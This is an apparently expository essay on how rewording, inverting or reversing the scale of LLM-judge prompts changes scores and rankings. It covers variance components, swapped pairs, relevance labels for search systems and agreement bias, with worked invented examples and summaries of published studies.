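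Geneticists have the same problem when plants or animals differ in how they respond to their environment. They call it genotype-by-environment interaction, where the genotype corresponds to the item and the environment to the prompt. *Gene-by-Temperature Interactions and Candidate Plasticity Genes for Morphological Traits in Drosophila melanogaster* compares lines of fruit flies at 17°C and 25°C. It uses the formula above, which it attributes to Robertson, and interprets the two terms as a change in scale and a change in ranking.

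Bančič, Gorjanc and Tolhurst (2024) explain in *A framework for simulating genotype-by-environment interaction using multiplicative models* that plant breeders care more about changes in rank than about changes in the size of a variety's lead. If the same variety is best in dry and wet fields, the breeder can select it even if its lead is larger in one than in the other. If a different variety is best in each, the breeder has to know which kind of field farmers will use.

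Ignoring the distinction can also make the wrong items look unstable. *Partitioning the forms of genotype-by-environment interaction in the reaction norm analysis* (Waters, van der Werf and colleagues, 2023) studied the yields of 652 barley genotypes in 15 environments. The researchers measured each genotype's stability by how steeply its estimated genetic value for yield rose or fell from poor environments to good ones. This measure had a correlation of only about 0.25 with a reference measure of changes in rank. Removing the part due to scale raised the correlation to between 0.80 and 0.85.

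The same mistake is easy to make with prompts. Between prompt 1 and its stretched version, W and Z move by 15 points and X and Y by 5. A researcher who listed the items most sensitive to wording would name W and Z, but they move more only because they are furthest from the mean.

The geneticists' formula uses estimates of lasting differences between genotypes, with measurement error removed. Language model scores still contain run-to-run noise when there is only one score per item and prompt, and this noise lowers r and inflates the correlation term.

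### Ceilings, rounding and ties

A prompt can hide differences between items even when the judge's underlying assessments differ by as much as before. A ceiling does this by tying good items at the top score, as in the earlier five-point example. Rounding can also create ties in the middle of the scale. Suppose a judge's underlying assessments of two essays are 2.4 and 2.6, which round to 2 and 3. A prompt that makes the judge more lenient by 0.2 on both essays raises the assessments to 2.6 and 2.8, which both round to 3, so the essays tie. The same shift could separate another pair that had been tied.

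Ceilings and rounding can create or break ties, but they can't put a worse item strictly above a better one. Software that prints a ranking must still put tied items in some order, perhaps alphabetical, so two items that tie under one prompt and differ under the next can appear to swap places. Counting tied pairs separately from swapped pairs avoids this confusion.

### From variance components to swapped pairs

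Variance components are hard to interpret for someone who only wants to know how much a ranking might change. The first step in translating them is the expected correlation between two prompts:

expected correlation = item component / (item component + residual component)

The item component is the covariance between scores under different prompts, and the sum of the item and residual components is the variance of scores under a single prompt. In the invented table, the ratio of the covariance to the variance is 533.3 / 633.3, or 0.84, the same as the average of the table's three correlations. The prompt component is not part of this ratio.

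If the scores follow a normal distribution, the correlation r also determines the share of item pairs that swap order. For two items picked at random, the difference between their scores under one prompt has correlation r with the difference under the other. The items swap if one difference is positive and the other negative. The probability of this is the angle whose cosine is r, divided by 180 degrees. For r = 0.9, the angle is about 26 degrees, so about 14% of pairs swap. Kendall's tau is 1 minus twice this share, or (2/π) × arcsin r.

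| Correlation between prompts | Kendall's tau | Pairs that swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 4.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.71 | 14% |
| 0.80 | 0.59 | 20% |
| 0.61 | 0.42 | 29% |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

At a correlation of 0.9, which researchers often describe as excellent, about one pair in seven changes places, more than most people would guess. If a prompt asks for the opposite property, r can be negative, and more than half the pairs then swap until the researcher re-keys the scores.

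Under Kishore's simulated components, rescoring the requests with the same model and prompt gives an expected correlation of 0.93, and about 12% of pairs swap order through noise alone. With a new prompt and the same model, the correlation is 0.84 and 18% swap. With a new prompt and a new model, it is 0.74 and 24% swap, so about half of these swaps would have happened without any change of prompt or model. The percentages are approximate because the scores are whole numbers from 0 to 5 with many ties.

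#### Close scores and short lists

The percentages in the table are averages over all pairs, but the risk for a given pair depends heavily on the gap between the two items' lasting scores. In the invented example, the residual component is 100, so the difference between two items' residuals has a standard deviation of about 14 points. If the residuals are normal, the chance that a new prompt puts two items in the wrong order is roughly 36% when their lasting scores are 5 points apart, 8% when they are 20 points apart, and 0.2% when they are 40 points apart.

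This matters for leaderboards, whose readers mostly want to know which of several good systems is best. Messing cites a study of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, in which removing 0.003% of the votes changed the top-ranked model. This change came from removing votes, not from rewording prompts, but it shows how small the gaps at the top can be.

An item ranked first under one prompt is probably good, but it is also more likely than most to have a residual that raised its score, and that advantage will not carry over to a new prompt. If scores are normally distributed and the correlation between two prompts is 0.9, about 31% of the items in the top tenth under one prompt fall out of it under the other. With a correlation of 0.61, about 60% do. Even at 0.9, which is rated "excellent" agreement, a company that shortlists the top tenth of job applicants would replace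 nearly a third of its shortlist by changing the prompt.

### Averaging items into groups

Many rankings order groups of items rather than single items. Espinal Maya averaged task scores into occupation scores, and leaderboards average the scores of a chatbot's answers to many questions. Averaging over many items usually makes a ranking steadier because the residuals partly cancel. How much averaging helps depends on two conditions.

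Averaging scores within groups of essays raises the correlation between prompts only if the groups really differ. Averaging 20 randomly chosen essays divides both the residual variance and the item variance (the variance due to lasting differences between essays) by 20, so their ratio and the correlation between prompts stay the same. If essays in the same group resemble one another, for instance because they come from the same school, averaging removes less of the item variance.

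The other condition is that the residuals in a group are independent. A prompt that mentions physical work may lower the scores of all manual tasks, and an occupation made up of such tasks will then drop no matter how many tasks it has. Likewise, a judging prompt that rewards length will raise the scores of all answers from a chatbot that writes long ones.

In an invented example, the variance between groups is 100, the variance between items within groups is 400, and the residual variance is 500. The scores of single items under two different prompts then have a correlation of (100 + 400) / 1,000, or 0.5. The middle column below assumes that all the residuals are independent. The right-hand column assumes that a tenth of the residual variance is common to all items in a group.

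| Items per group | Correlation, independent residuals | Correlation, one-tenth shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 0.66 |

For 20 items, the lasting variance of a group average is 100 + 400/20 = 120. If the residuals are independent, they add 500/20 = 25, and the correlation is 120/145, or 0.83. If a tenth of the residual variance is shared across a group's items, the residuals add 50 + 450/20 = 72.5, and the correlation falls to 120/192.5, or 0.62. In the shared case, the correlation can't exceed 100/150, or 0.67, however many items are used, so at least a quarter of group pairs would still swap order. An analysis of single items wouldn't reveal this, because both cases look identical in the first row. Detecting it requires a separate term for the interaction between group and prompt.

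Messing also points out that averaging over more items reduces the variance due to items, but not the variance due to the choice of prompt and judge. A confidence interval that ignores the prompt and judge variance narrows as items are added, so it becomes more likely to miss the true value. In Messing's analyses of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that allowed for these choices.

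### Reliability of order and reliability of level

Generalizability theory has two measures of reliability, which differ in what they count as error. The *generalizability coefficient* is for uses that depend on order. With k prompts and one model, it is

item component / (item component + residual component / k)

The *dependability coefficient* is for uses that depend on the level of the scores, such as pass marks. It also counts the prompt component as error:

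item component / (item component + residual component / k + prompt component / k)

For a single prompt in the invented table, the generalizability coefficient is 0.84 and the dependability coefficient is 533.3 / 716.7, or 0.74. With one prompt, the generalizability coefficient is the expected correlation between two prompts, so the table of swapped pairs applies to it directly. The dependability coefficient is never higher than the generalizability coefficient, and the two are equal only when the prompt component is zero.

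When a study also varies the model, the error in the generalizability coefficient includes every interaction that involves items, plus run-to-run noise. The error in the dependability coefficient also includes the effects of prompts and models and the interaction between them. For one call to one model with one prompt, Kishore's values are 0.74 for the order of items (generalizability) and 0.67 for the level of their scores (dependability).

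The generalizability coefficient counts stretch as error, although stretch doesn't change the order of the items, so it can understate how stable a ranking is. If each item has its own randomly chosen prompt, differences in leniency between prompts do affect the order, so the dependability coefficient for one prompt is the right measure even for a ranking.

### Rankings when the comparison prompt changes

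There is less direct evidence about how rewording a judging prompt affects rankings than about how it affects scores. Padolsey gives one example in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, an essay from the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. A model compared haiku in pairs, and an Elo calculation, a method from chess, turned its choices into a ranking. When only the comparison template changed, the ranking "significantly reshuffled", with a "crossover score" of 66 (lower is better).

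It is hard to say how serious this was, because the essay describes a single test and doesn't give the range of the crossover score or the result of repeating the same template. Run-to-run noise may account for some of the reshuffling. Still, the finding shows that comparing items in pairs doesn't guarantee a stable order.

Pairwise comparison has its own bias. In Padolsey's tests, judges across eight models picked "Response B" about 61% of the time, and small changes to the wording or labels could move this preference by 5 to 10 percentage points or more. Showing each pair in both orders cancels a constant preference for one position, much as scoring all items with one prompt cancels leniency. If each pair appears only once, an item's rank depends partly on how often it was in the favoured position.

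### When the scoring rule causes the reordering

Several studies report that rankings of language models change when the test questions are reworded. They vary the prompt given to the models being tested, not the judge's prompt, so the models are the items. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that much of the instability came from how researchers had marked the answers.

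They tested seven models on six sets of questions, each with twelve prompt templates. For most sets they marked the answers in two ways, by fixed rules and with an LLM judge. The fixed rules varied with the set. For multiple-choice questions, they took the option to which the model gave the highest probability. For questions about stories, they counted the words an answer shared with the correct one, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks if the expected answer is "50 years". For the other method, they gave an LLM judge the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and asked if the two answers matched.

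The table gives the average Spearman's rho between the rankings from different templates. Each row uses the same models for both methods.

| Test | Models | Fixed rule | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
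| MATH (mathematics) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

For NarrativeQA, the paper's text gives 0.40 for the fixed rule, but its table gives 0.59. With either figure, the judge's rankings were steadier than the fixed rule's in every test except MATH, where the fixed rule already recognised different ways of writing the same answer.

A marking rule can create an interaction between model and template. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under the fixed rule, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. If a template leads one model, but not the others, to answer in a form the rule handles badly, it lowers that model's rank without any change in the model's ability.

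Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. The evidence is strong for ARC-Challenge, but on GPQA Diamond the rankings of the four models under different prompts still had an average correlation of only 0.50 when the judge scored the answers. The correlation rose to 0.90 when the researchers added three commercial models, but this didn't make the original four any easier to tell apart. The larger set probably just contained more pairs of models with very different scores, as it did on ARC-Challenge, where the commercial models answered 94% to 96% of questions correctly and the others 83% to 90%.

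The experiment also doesn't show that judges are insensitive to the wording of their own prompts, because each test used only one judging prompt. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge barely changed the rank correlation, but that changed the judge rather than the wording. The judges were also checking answers against a correct one, which is much easier than rating an essay's quality.

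### Relevance labels and rankings of search systems

Search research offers a better test of how wording affects rankings, because it has both individual labels and the averages built from them. People, or an LLM judge in their place, grade how relevant each passage is to a query, often from 0 to 3. Each pair of query and passage is an item. The grades are used to score each search system's results, averaged over many items, and the systems are ranked by score.

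#### Poor agreement on labels, good agreement on rankings

*Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues, 2025) compared 42 sets of LLM labels from a competition with eight participating teams. The sets covered 25 queries and about 4,400 query–passage pairs. Agreement with the human labels was poor. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.06 to 0.29. Yet Kendall's tau between the system rankings from LLM and human labels ranged from 0.83 to 0.95, so only about 2% to 9% of the pairs of systems were in opposite orders in the two rankings.

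The organisers ran the same models with three prompts, so the effect of wording can be examined separately. One was a simple request for a grade, one included an instruction to reason first, and one came from earlier work by Thomas and others.

| Model | Prompt | Kappa for labels | Tau for systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Simple | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Reasoning first | 0.13 | 0.93 |
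| GPT-3.5-turbo | Thomas | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4-32k | Simple | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4-32k | Reasoning first | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4-32k | Thomas | 0.23 | 0.92 |

Better labels didn't reliably produce a better ranking. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the simple prompt had the lowest kappa in the table, but its ranking was closer to the human ranking than the Thomas prompt's was. Each ranking is compared only with the human one, but the figures imply that GPT-3.5-turbo's reasoning and Thomas prompts ordered between 3% and 10% of the pairs of systems differently.

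Leniency explains part of the contrast. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) notes that earlier studies typically found a tau above 0.85, although LLM judges often gave higher grades than people. A lenient judge gets many labels wrong, but it is lenient towards all the systems, so most of the effect cancels. In an extreme case, three of the competition entries had a kappa of exactly zero when Rahmani and colleagues checked whether they could separate the top grade from the other three. A judge that never awarded the top grade would get the same kappa. Yet the three entries had a tau of 0.94, among the highest in the competition.

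#### Two prompts for the same judges

In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) examined how much labels depend on who writes the prompt. They asked 15 researchers and 15 language models to write prompts from the same guidelines, and kept 24 prompts for each of three kinds of judgement. When GPT-4o labelled passages as relevant or not relevant, the average kappa with human labels was 0.43 for prompts written by models and 0.27 for those written by people. The standard deviations were about 0.05 and 0.31, so some of the researchers' prompts worked far better than others. The study compared only labels, not rankings of systems.

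In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) compared the best human-written prompt from that collection with UMBRELA, a widely used prompt that breaks relevance into several aspects. They tested both prompts with five models. They report that the correlations between the resulting system rankings and the human ranking were typically within 0.01 to 0.03 of each other, and conclude that the rankings are relatively robust to the wording.

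They also found larger differences. For a measure based on the first ten results, GPT-4o's Spearman's rho was 0.73 with the human-written prompt and 0.83 with UMBRELA. MiniMax's rose from 0.77 to 0.84 and Ministral's from 0.76 to 0.82. With the first fifty results, the difference between prompts shrank to 0.05 for GPT-4o and 0.01 for the other models, perhaps because a longer list averages out more of the disagreement.

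Under UMBRELA, Ministral ranked the systems better even though its labels agreed less with the human ones, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.33 instead of 0.49.

For these rankings, Gienapp and colleagues kept a set of human labels for each query and used LLM labels only to fill the gaps, which should make the rankings from different prompts more alike. They also tested treating every passage without a human label as irrelevant. This requires no judgement, but it still gave a rank correlation (rho) of 0.70 on one measure of the first fifty results. A fairly high rank correlation is therefore weak evidence that the labels are good.

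#### The same prompt with a newer model

The same prompt can also produce different labels when the model changes. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested two fixed judging prompts on successive versions of several models. With one of the prompts, UMBRELA, on one collection of queries, the share of labels that exactly matched the human ones fell from 60% with GPT-4o mini to 39% with GPT-5 mini. The Pearson correlation with the human grades hardly changed, from 0.550 to 0.544. The drop in exact matches came mostly from the newer model using the scale differently, not from greater disagreement about which passages were relevant.

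The reverse happened when Gemini 3.6 Flash replaced version 3.5 under the other prompt, which uses a list of questions that a relevant passage should answer. Exact matches rose from 54% to 60%, while the correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.21. A judge can match more labels by giving the most common grade more often, without improving the ranking.

Yu and colleagues' results bear on rankings that mix old and new labels, although their study didn't rank search systems. Grading some systems' results with GPT-4o mini and others' with GPT-5 mini would let the difference in the models' leniency affect the ranking, even where the correlation is stable.

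#### The best systems

A high correlation across a whole list of systems can hide errors in the ranking of the best ones. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that a high correlation is easier to achieve with a larger and more varied set of systems, because a judge gets credit for separating good systems from bad ones even if it can't tell the best ones apart. It cites work by Clarke and Dietz in which LLM judges did not reliably identify the best systems. In Gienapp and colleagues' results, the measure that varied most between sources of labels depends only on the position of the first relevant passage, so a single label can decide a query's score.

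Averaging also can't remove a judge's bias toward one type of system. Rahmani and colleagues describe an experiment in which Clarke and Dietz built a search system that selected its results with a procedure like the one used to produce the LLM labels. The system consistently did better under those labels than under human ones.

Human labels are also an imperfect standard. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, systems were ranked by the share of relevant passages in their first ten results. The rankings from LLM labels had a tau between 0.79 and 0.87 with the reference ranking, so none of the LLM judges reached the minimum of 0.9 that *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* suggests for replacing human labels. But labels from one of the human annotators moved the third-placed system down to ninth, possibly in part because that annotator had labelled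 99 fewer query–document pairs than the reference set contained.

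## Asking the opposite question: inverted constructs and reversed scales

Most of the rewordings so far asked about a property in one direction, so that a higher score meant more of it. Researchers sometimes ask the opposite question, either to test whether a judge agrees with whatever the prompt suggests or to cover the low end of a construct. They must then reverse the scores before combining them with the others. Doing so assumes that the two questions are opposites, which often isn't true.

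### Four kinds of inversion

| Inversion | Direct version | Inverted version | Exact complement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated predicate | Is this text toxic? | Is this text non-toxic? | In logic, yes |
| Opposite construct | How much can AI help with this task? | How resistant is this task to AI? | No |
| Reversed number labels | 5 = excellent, 1 = very poor | 1 = excellent, 5 = very poor | Yes |
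| Reversed criterion | The answer gives the correct dose | The answer does not give the correct dose | Only if the new criterion is a plain negation |

Two yes-or-no statements are exact complements if one of them must be true and the other false. Logicians call such pairs contradictories, and "alive" and "dead" are an example. "Small" and "large" are only contraries, because nothing can be both but many things are neither.

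Many questionnaires mix ordinary statements with reverse-worded ones, and survey researchers have argued about this for decades. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* (2025), a review of that literature, describes a study by Kam and others that asked people about their height. Tall people agree with "I am tall" and disagree with "I am short", and short people do the reverse, but people of average height disagree with both. A statistical model that treats the two statements as exact opposites will count people of average height as inconsistent, although their answers are logical. The review acknowledges that many of its other claims about language still need testing, but this one doesn't depend on an experiment.

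As with height, opposite questions about a job task may not produce opposite scores. A task can score low on both AI help and resistance to AI if today's systems are little use for it but nothing about the task would keep a better system from doing it. The radiology report mentioned earlier could score high on both, because AI speeds up the work but a licensed radiologist must still sign the report. In either case, subtracting the resistance score from 100 would give the wrong score for AI help, even if the judge made no errors.

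Moral questions have a similar gap, because someone who thinks an action is permitted but not required can reject both "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store" without contradiction. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 language models 14 dilemmas and asked them to agree or disagree with statements like these. The gap hardly mattered in practice. Human coders read 198 of the answers and found only one that treated the action as permitted but not required.

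Even a plain negation can be ambiguous in ordinary language. According to the review, "I am not very happy" could come from someone who feels neutral or from someone who is miserable. People are also more likely to read some negated adjectives as their opposites than others, so "not big" may suggest "small" more or less strongly than "not small" suggests "big".

Reversing the number labels avoids these problems. It changes only the numbers attached to the descriptions of good and bad work, so a different verdict can't come from a change in the criterion's meaning.

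### Re-keying and what happens without it

Re-keying turns an inverted score back to the original direction:

re-keyed score = lowest value + highest value − score

The re-keyed score is 100 minus the original score on a scale from 0 to 100, and 6 minus the original score on a scale from 1 to 5. Subtracting from 5 instead of 6 is an easy mistake that makes every re-keyed score one point too low. Re-keying leaves the spread of a column unchanged and reverses the sign of its correlation with every other column.

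Suppose prompt 3 in the invented table had asked the opposite question and the judge had exactly inverted its earlier scores. W, X, Y and Z would get 70, 80, 30 and 40 instead of 30, 20, 70 and 60. The table shows the averages over all three prompts with and without re-keying.

| Item | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3, inverted | Average without re-keying | Average with re-keying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
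| W | 20 | 35 | 70 | 41.7 | 28.3 |
| X | 40 | 55 | 80 | 58.3 | 38.3 |
| Y | 60 | 75 | 30 | 55.0 | 68.3 |
| Z | 80 | 95 | 40 | 71.7 | 78.3 |

Without re-keying, X overtakes Y, and the gap between the best and worst items shrinks from 50 points to 30. The analysis of variance changes even more:

| Source | Sum of squares, re-keyed | Share | Sum of squares, not re-keyed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
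| Item | 5,100 | 78% | 1,366.7 | 22% |
| Prompt | 866.7 | 13% | 466.7 | 8% |
| Residual | 600 | 9% | 4,333.3 | 70% |

Forgetting to re-key moves most of the variance from the items to the residual. The item and residual sums of squares add up to 5,700 in both analyses, because the scores within each column are equally spread out with or without re-keying. The judgements are also the same, but a reader of the last column would conclude that the scores mostly reflect noise or idiosyncratic responses to wording.

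The mistake is easier to see in the variance components. The item component falls from 533.3 to −88.9 because two of the three covariances between prompts are now negative.

The damage can be worked out in advance for prompts that would agree perfectly after re-keying. If m of k prompts are inverted and nobody re-keys them, the items' share of the item and residual sums of squares is

((k − 2m) / k)²

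With one inverted prompt out of four, the share is (2/4)², or 25%, when it should be 100%, and the item component is exactly zero. With two inverted prompts, the share is zero, because each item's high scores on one question cancel its low scores on the other, so every item has the same average.

As a quick check, researchers can correlate the scores from an inverted prompt with those from the direct prompts. The correlation should be negative before re-keying and positive afterwards. If it is already positive before re-keying, the judge may have scored the inverted prompt as if it were direct, or the two properties may not be opposites. Researchers should choose which prompts to re-key from the wording, not the correlations, because flipping the columns that correlate negatively would create some apparent agreement even among random numbers.

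### Agreement bias

Survey designers introduced reverse-worded questions to guard against people who agree with everything. In 1932, Rensis Likert suggested that half the statements in an attitude scale should point in each direction. A person who agrees with all of them then gets a total near the middle instead of an extreme one.

The same idea works for a judge. Let T be the score an item deserves on a scale from 0 to 100, and suppose the judge adds a constant a to every answer. It then answers the direct question with T + a and the inverse question with 100 − T + a, which re-keying turns into T − a. With T = 60 and a = 8, the two scores are 68 and 52, and their mean is 60.

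Other faults look different in the same two questions:

| Judge | Direct score | Inverse score | Inverse, re-keyed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Agrees too readily (a = 8) | 68 | 48 | 52 | 60 |
| Thinks too well of the item (by 8) | 68 | 32 | 68 | 68 |
| Ignores the inversion | 60 | 60 | 40 | 50 |

Averaging removes agreement bias but not generosity. If a judge overrates an essay, it will give high marks for quality and low marks for lack of quality, and both scores will be too high after re-keying. Averaging does harm if the judge ignores the inversion, because every item then gets a mean of 50 regardless of its quality.

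If a is the same for all items, it raises every direct score and lowers every re-keyed score by the same amount. Analysis of variance counts this as a prompt effect, and the order of the items doesn't change. If a varies between items, the variation appears as an item-by-prompt interaction and can change the order. For example, suppose two items both deserve 60, but the agreement bias is 8 for the first and 2 for the second. The direct question gives them 68 and 62, and the re-keyed inverse gives them 52 and 58, so the two questions rank the items in opposite orders. Each item's mean across the two questions is still 60. Averaging therefore removes the bias even when a varies between items, as long as a is the same for both questions about any one item.

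The raw scores also give an estimate of a. In the example, 68 and 48 add up to 116, and the excess over 100 is 2a, so a is about 8. This works only for exact complements. A man of average height might score 30 for "tall" and 30 for "short", and the formula would give a bias of −20 where there is none.

Survey researchers have found other reasons for mismatched answers besides a tendency to agree, and the review lists two that could also affect a judge. Some respondents miss the word "not". Others understand it but tick the wrong end of the scale because they have to reverse their answer in their heads.

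### Yes-or-no questions and their negations

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, tested 14 judges with pairs of opposite yes-or-no questions. The judges assessed 1,000 answers for truthfulness, 1,000 texts for toxicity, 1,000 sentences for grammar, and 300 responses for concrete help with a prohibited goal (jailbreak detection). A judge should say yes to one question in each pair and no to the other, so giving the same answer to both is a contradiction.

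The inversions took different forms. The toxicity pair asked if a text was "toxic" or "non-toxic", the truthfulness pair used "truthful" and "not truthful", and the grammar pair used "correct" and "incorrect". The jailbreak pair asked whether the response had provided or avoided guidance.

Every judge sometimes gave contradictory answers. The average contradiction rate over the four tasks ranged from 5.69% for GPT-5-mini to 66.29% for LLaMA 3.2 1B, the smallest model. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives the share of yes answers over both questions, minus the 50% a consistent judge would give.

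| Judge | Contradictory pairs | Excess of yes answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 66.3% | +0.2 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 7.9% | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.5% | −18.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.0% | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | −0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 5.8% | −1.4 |

The contradiction rate counts pairs with two yeses and pairs with two noes together, while the excess is half the difference between them. LLaMA 3.2 1B, the least consistent judge in the study, gave contradictory answers on two pairs in three. Yet it had almost no overall tendency to agree, because its double yeses and double noes nearly cancelled across the tasks. Its average a was close to zero, although the individual values were large. A researcher who checked only for an overall agreement bias would have missed this inconsistency.

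Qwen 2.5 3B leaned clearly toward answering no. Its figures imply that it answered no to both questions in nearly half of all pairs, and when Hwang and colleagues read a sample of its answers, they found that it often said no by default.

All four LLaMA judges leaned towards yes, all four OpenAI judges leaned towards no, and the six Qwen judges split evenly. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the direction is an intrinsic property of each model family. The evidence for this is rather weak, because no judge except Qwen 2.5 3B had an excess larger than about 3.5 points, and there were only four models each from the LLaMA and OpenAI families. Judges also said yes more often than their overall rates would predict on toxicity and grammar questions, and less often on truthfulness and jailbreak questions.

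Run-to-run noise explains little of this, at least for the one judge that Hwang and colleagues checked. They gave GPT-5-mini the same prompt three times for each item, and its answers disagreed on 0.8% of items. Three runs have more chances to disagree than two, so the gap between 0.8% and 5.69% would probably be a little wider if they had compared only two runs.

Some of the contradictions may come from borderline items. In one jailbreak example, GPT-5 judged a response describing a video game that glorified violence against civilians. It answered yes when asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, because the response listed specific design elements. It also answered yes when asked whether the response avoided concrete guidance, because the description was only high-level. Both reasons are defensible, since the response gave some detail but not much. The judge had no fixed threshold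 for how much detail counts as guidance. A rubric that defined one might remove contradictions like this, but it wouldn't help with a judge that answers no to every question.

#### Should and should not

Elkins and Chun found that the smallest models they tested leaned strongly towards disagreeing. Let p0 be the share of "agree" answers to the "should" wording and p1 the share for "should not". If a model is consistent and never calls an action merely permitted, p0 and p1 add up to 1, so p0 + p1 − 1 measures twice the agreement bias. This value was −0.54 for four open-weight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, −0.08 for American commercial models and +0.16 for a group of Chinese models.

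The small models agreed with each version only about a quarter of the time. Re-keying and averaging gives about 50% support for the actions, but any respondent that says "disagree" equally often to both versions gets that score. The mean here is therefore not evidence of a balanced view of hard dilemmas, and it gives no information about the models' support for robbery or any other action.

The written reasons suggest that some models reached one conclusion and reported another. Among the answers the human coders read, 13% gave reasons that contradicted the stated decision (32% for the small models). The answer format probably contributed, because it asked for the decision before the reasons. Survey respondents make a similar mistake when they understand the question but tick the wrong end of the scale. Elkins and Chun also report that, on their measure, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1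 shifted 57% less with framing than the version without reasoning. That measure also covered more complicated rewordings, so the figure isn't only about negation.

### Reversing the numbers on the scale

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, isolated the effect of the numbers. They had seven judges score five collections of texts, from article summaries to chatbot answers, on scales of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. Each judge scored every item with the normal scale, with the scale reversed so that 1 meant excellent, and again with the normal scale. The prompts were otherwise identical, character for character.

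The second normal run is needed because a judge's scores can vary between identical runs, even at temperature zero. The researchers took the share of scores that matched between the two normal runs and subtracted the share that matched between the normal and re-keyed reversed runs. They call the difference the deficit. The table shows it for four of the judges on SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries rated for coherence, consistency and relevance.

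| Judge | Identical scores, same scale | Identical scores, reversed scale | Deficit (percentage points) | Extra change in system ranking (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 65% | 25 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 81% | 17 | 0.022 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 | −0.016 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 81% | 78% | 3 | −0.003 |

The reversal causes nearly all of Gemma's disagreement, since Gemma almost always reproduces its own scores on a repeat run. Most of GPT-5.4's disagreement would have occurred without the reversal, even though the two models look equally robust in the third column. Accounting for the repeat run moves Gemma from second to sixth of the seven judges for robustness.

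The deficit was never negative in the 35 combinations of judge and collection, and in 30 of them it exceeded 2 percentage points, the researchers' threshold for practical importance. The largest was 33 points, for Gemma on the ten-point scale. Larger models did not necessarily have smaller deficits, as Qwen3.5 122B had a larger one than Qwen3.5 27B on four of the five collections.

The deficit also varied by criterion. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on consistency, which requires checking a summary's claims against the source, and their largest on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that judges rely less on the numbers when they have something external to check against, but one of their own results counts against this. In another collection, safety was among the most affected even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

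The reversed scale also seems harder to use. In a further check on part of SummEval, GPT-4o mini reproduced its own scores 90% of the time with the normal scale and 87% with the reversed one. Including both figures in the baseline lowers the model's deficit from 25 to 23 points, so the extra noise explains only a small part of the deficit.

#### Effects on rankings

The deficit counts identical scores, so a uniform shift can raise it without changing the order of the items.

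The researchers therefore also ranked the systems that had written the texts. They compared Kendall's tau between the two normal runs with tau between the normal and reversed runs. In 25 of the 35 combinations, reversing the scale changed the ranking no more than repeating the normal run did. This was true even for Gemma on the ten-point scale, despite its 33-point deficit. Most of the effect on single scores either affected all systems similarly or averaged out.

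There were exceptions. On BiGGen-Bench, where each question has its own rubric, the tau between GPT-4o mini's two rankings was only 0.29, and the top system changed for two of the seven judges. But BiGGen-Bench has only four systems, so a single swapped pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.67. In two other combinations, tau fell from 1 to −1, a complete reversal of the ranking. Such large changes happen easily when there are very few systems to rank, and the paper gives no intervals for them.

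#### Averaging the two directions

Kim and colleagues then averaged each normal score with its re-keyed reversed score, the remedy suggested by the algebra. In 13 of 14 combinations, the average agreed better with human ratings of single items than a single normal run did. The gains in tau were small, between 0.003 and 0.040. On the three collections where the task was to pick the better of two answers, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations and fell in two.

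This comparison favours averaging, because an average of two runs should beat a single run even if both runs use the same scale. A fairer comparison in an appendix compares the mixed average with the average of two normal runs and with that of two reversed runs, for four judges on five collections. Across the 20 combinations of judge and collection, the mixed average was clearly better than two normal runs in four and clearly worse in two. It never differed clearly from two reversed runs.

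Gemma's results on RewardBench, a collection of paired answers, show why both comparisons are needed. The mixed average was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than two normal runs but only 0.2 points more accurate than two reversed ones. The gain therefore seems to come from the reversed scale working better for that judge on that task, rather than from opposite errors cancelling. Averaging whole-number scores also creates half points, which changes the number of ties and can affect both measures of agreement.

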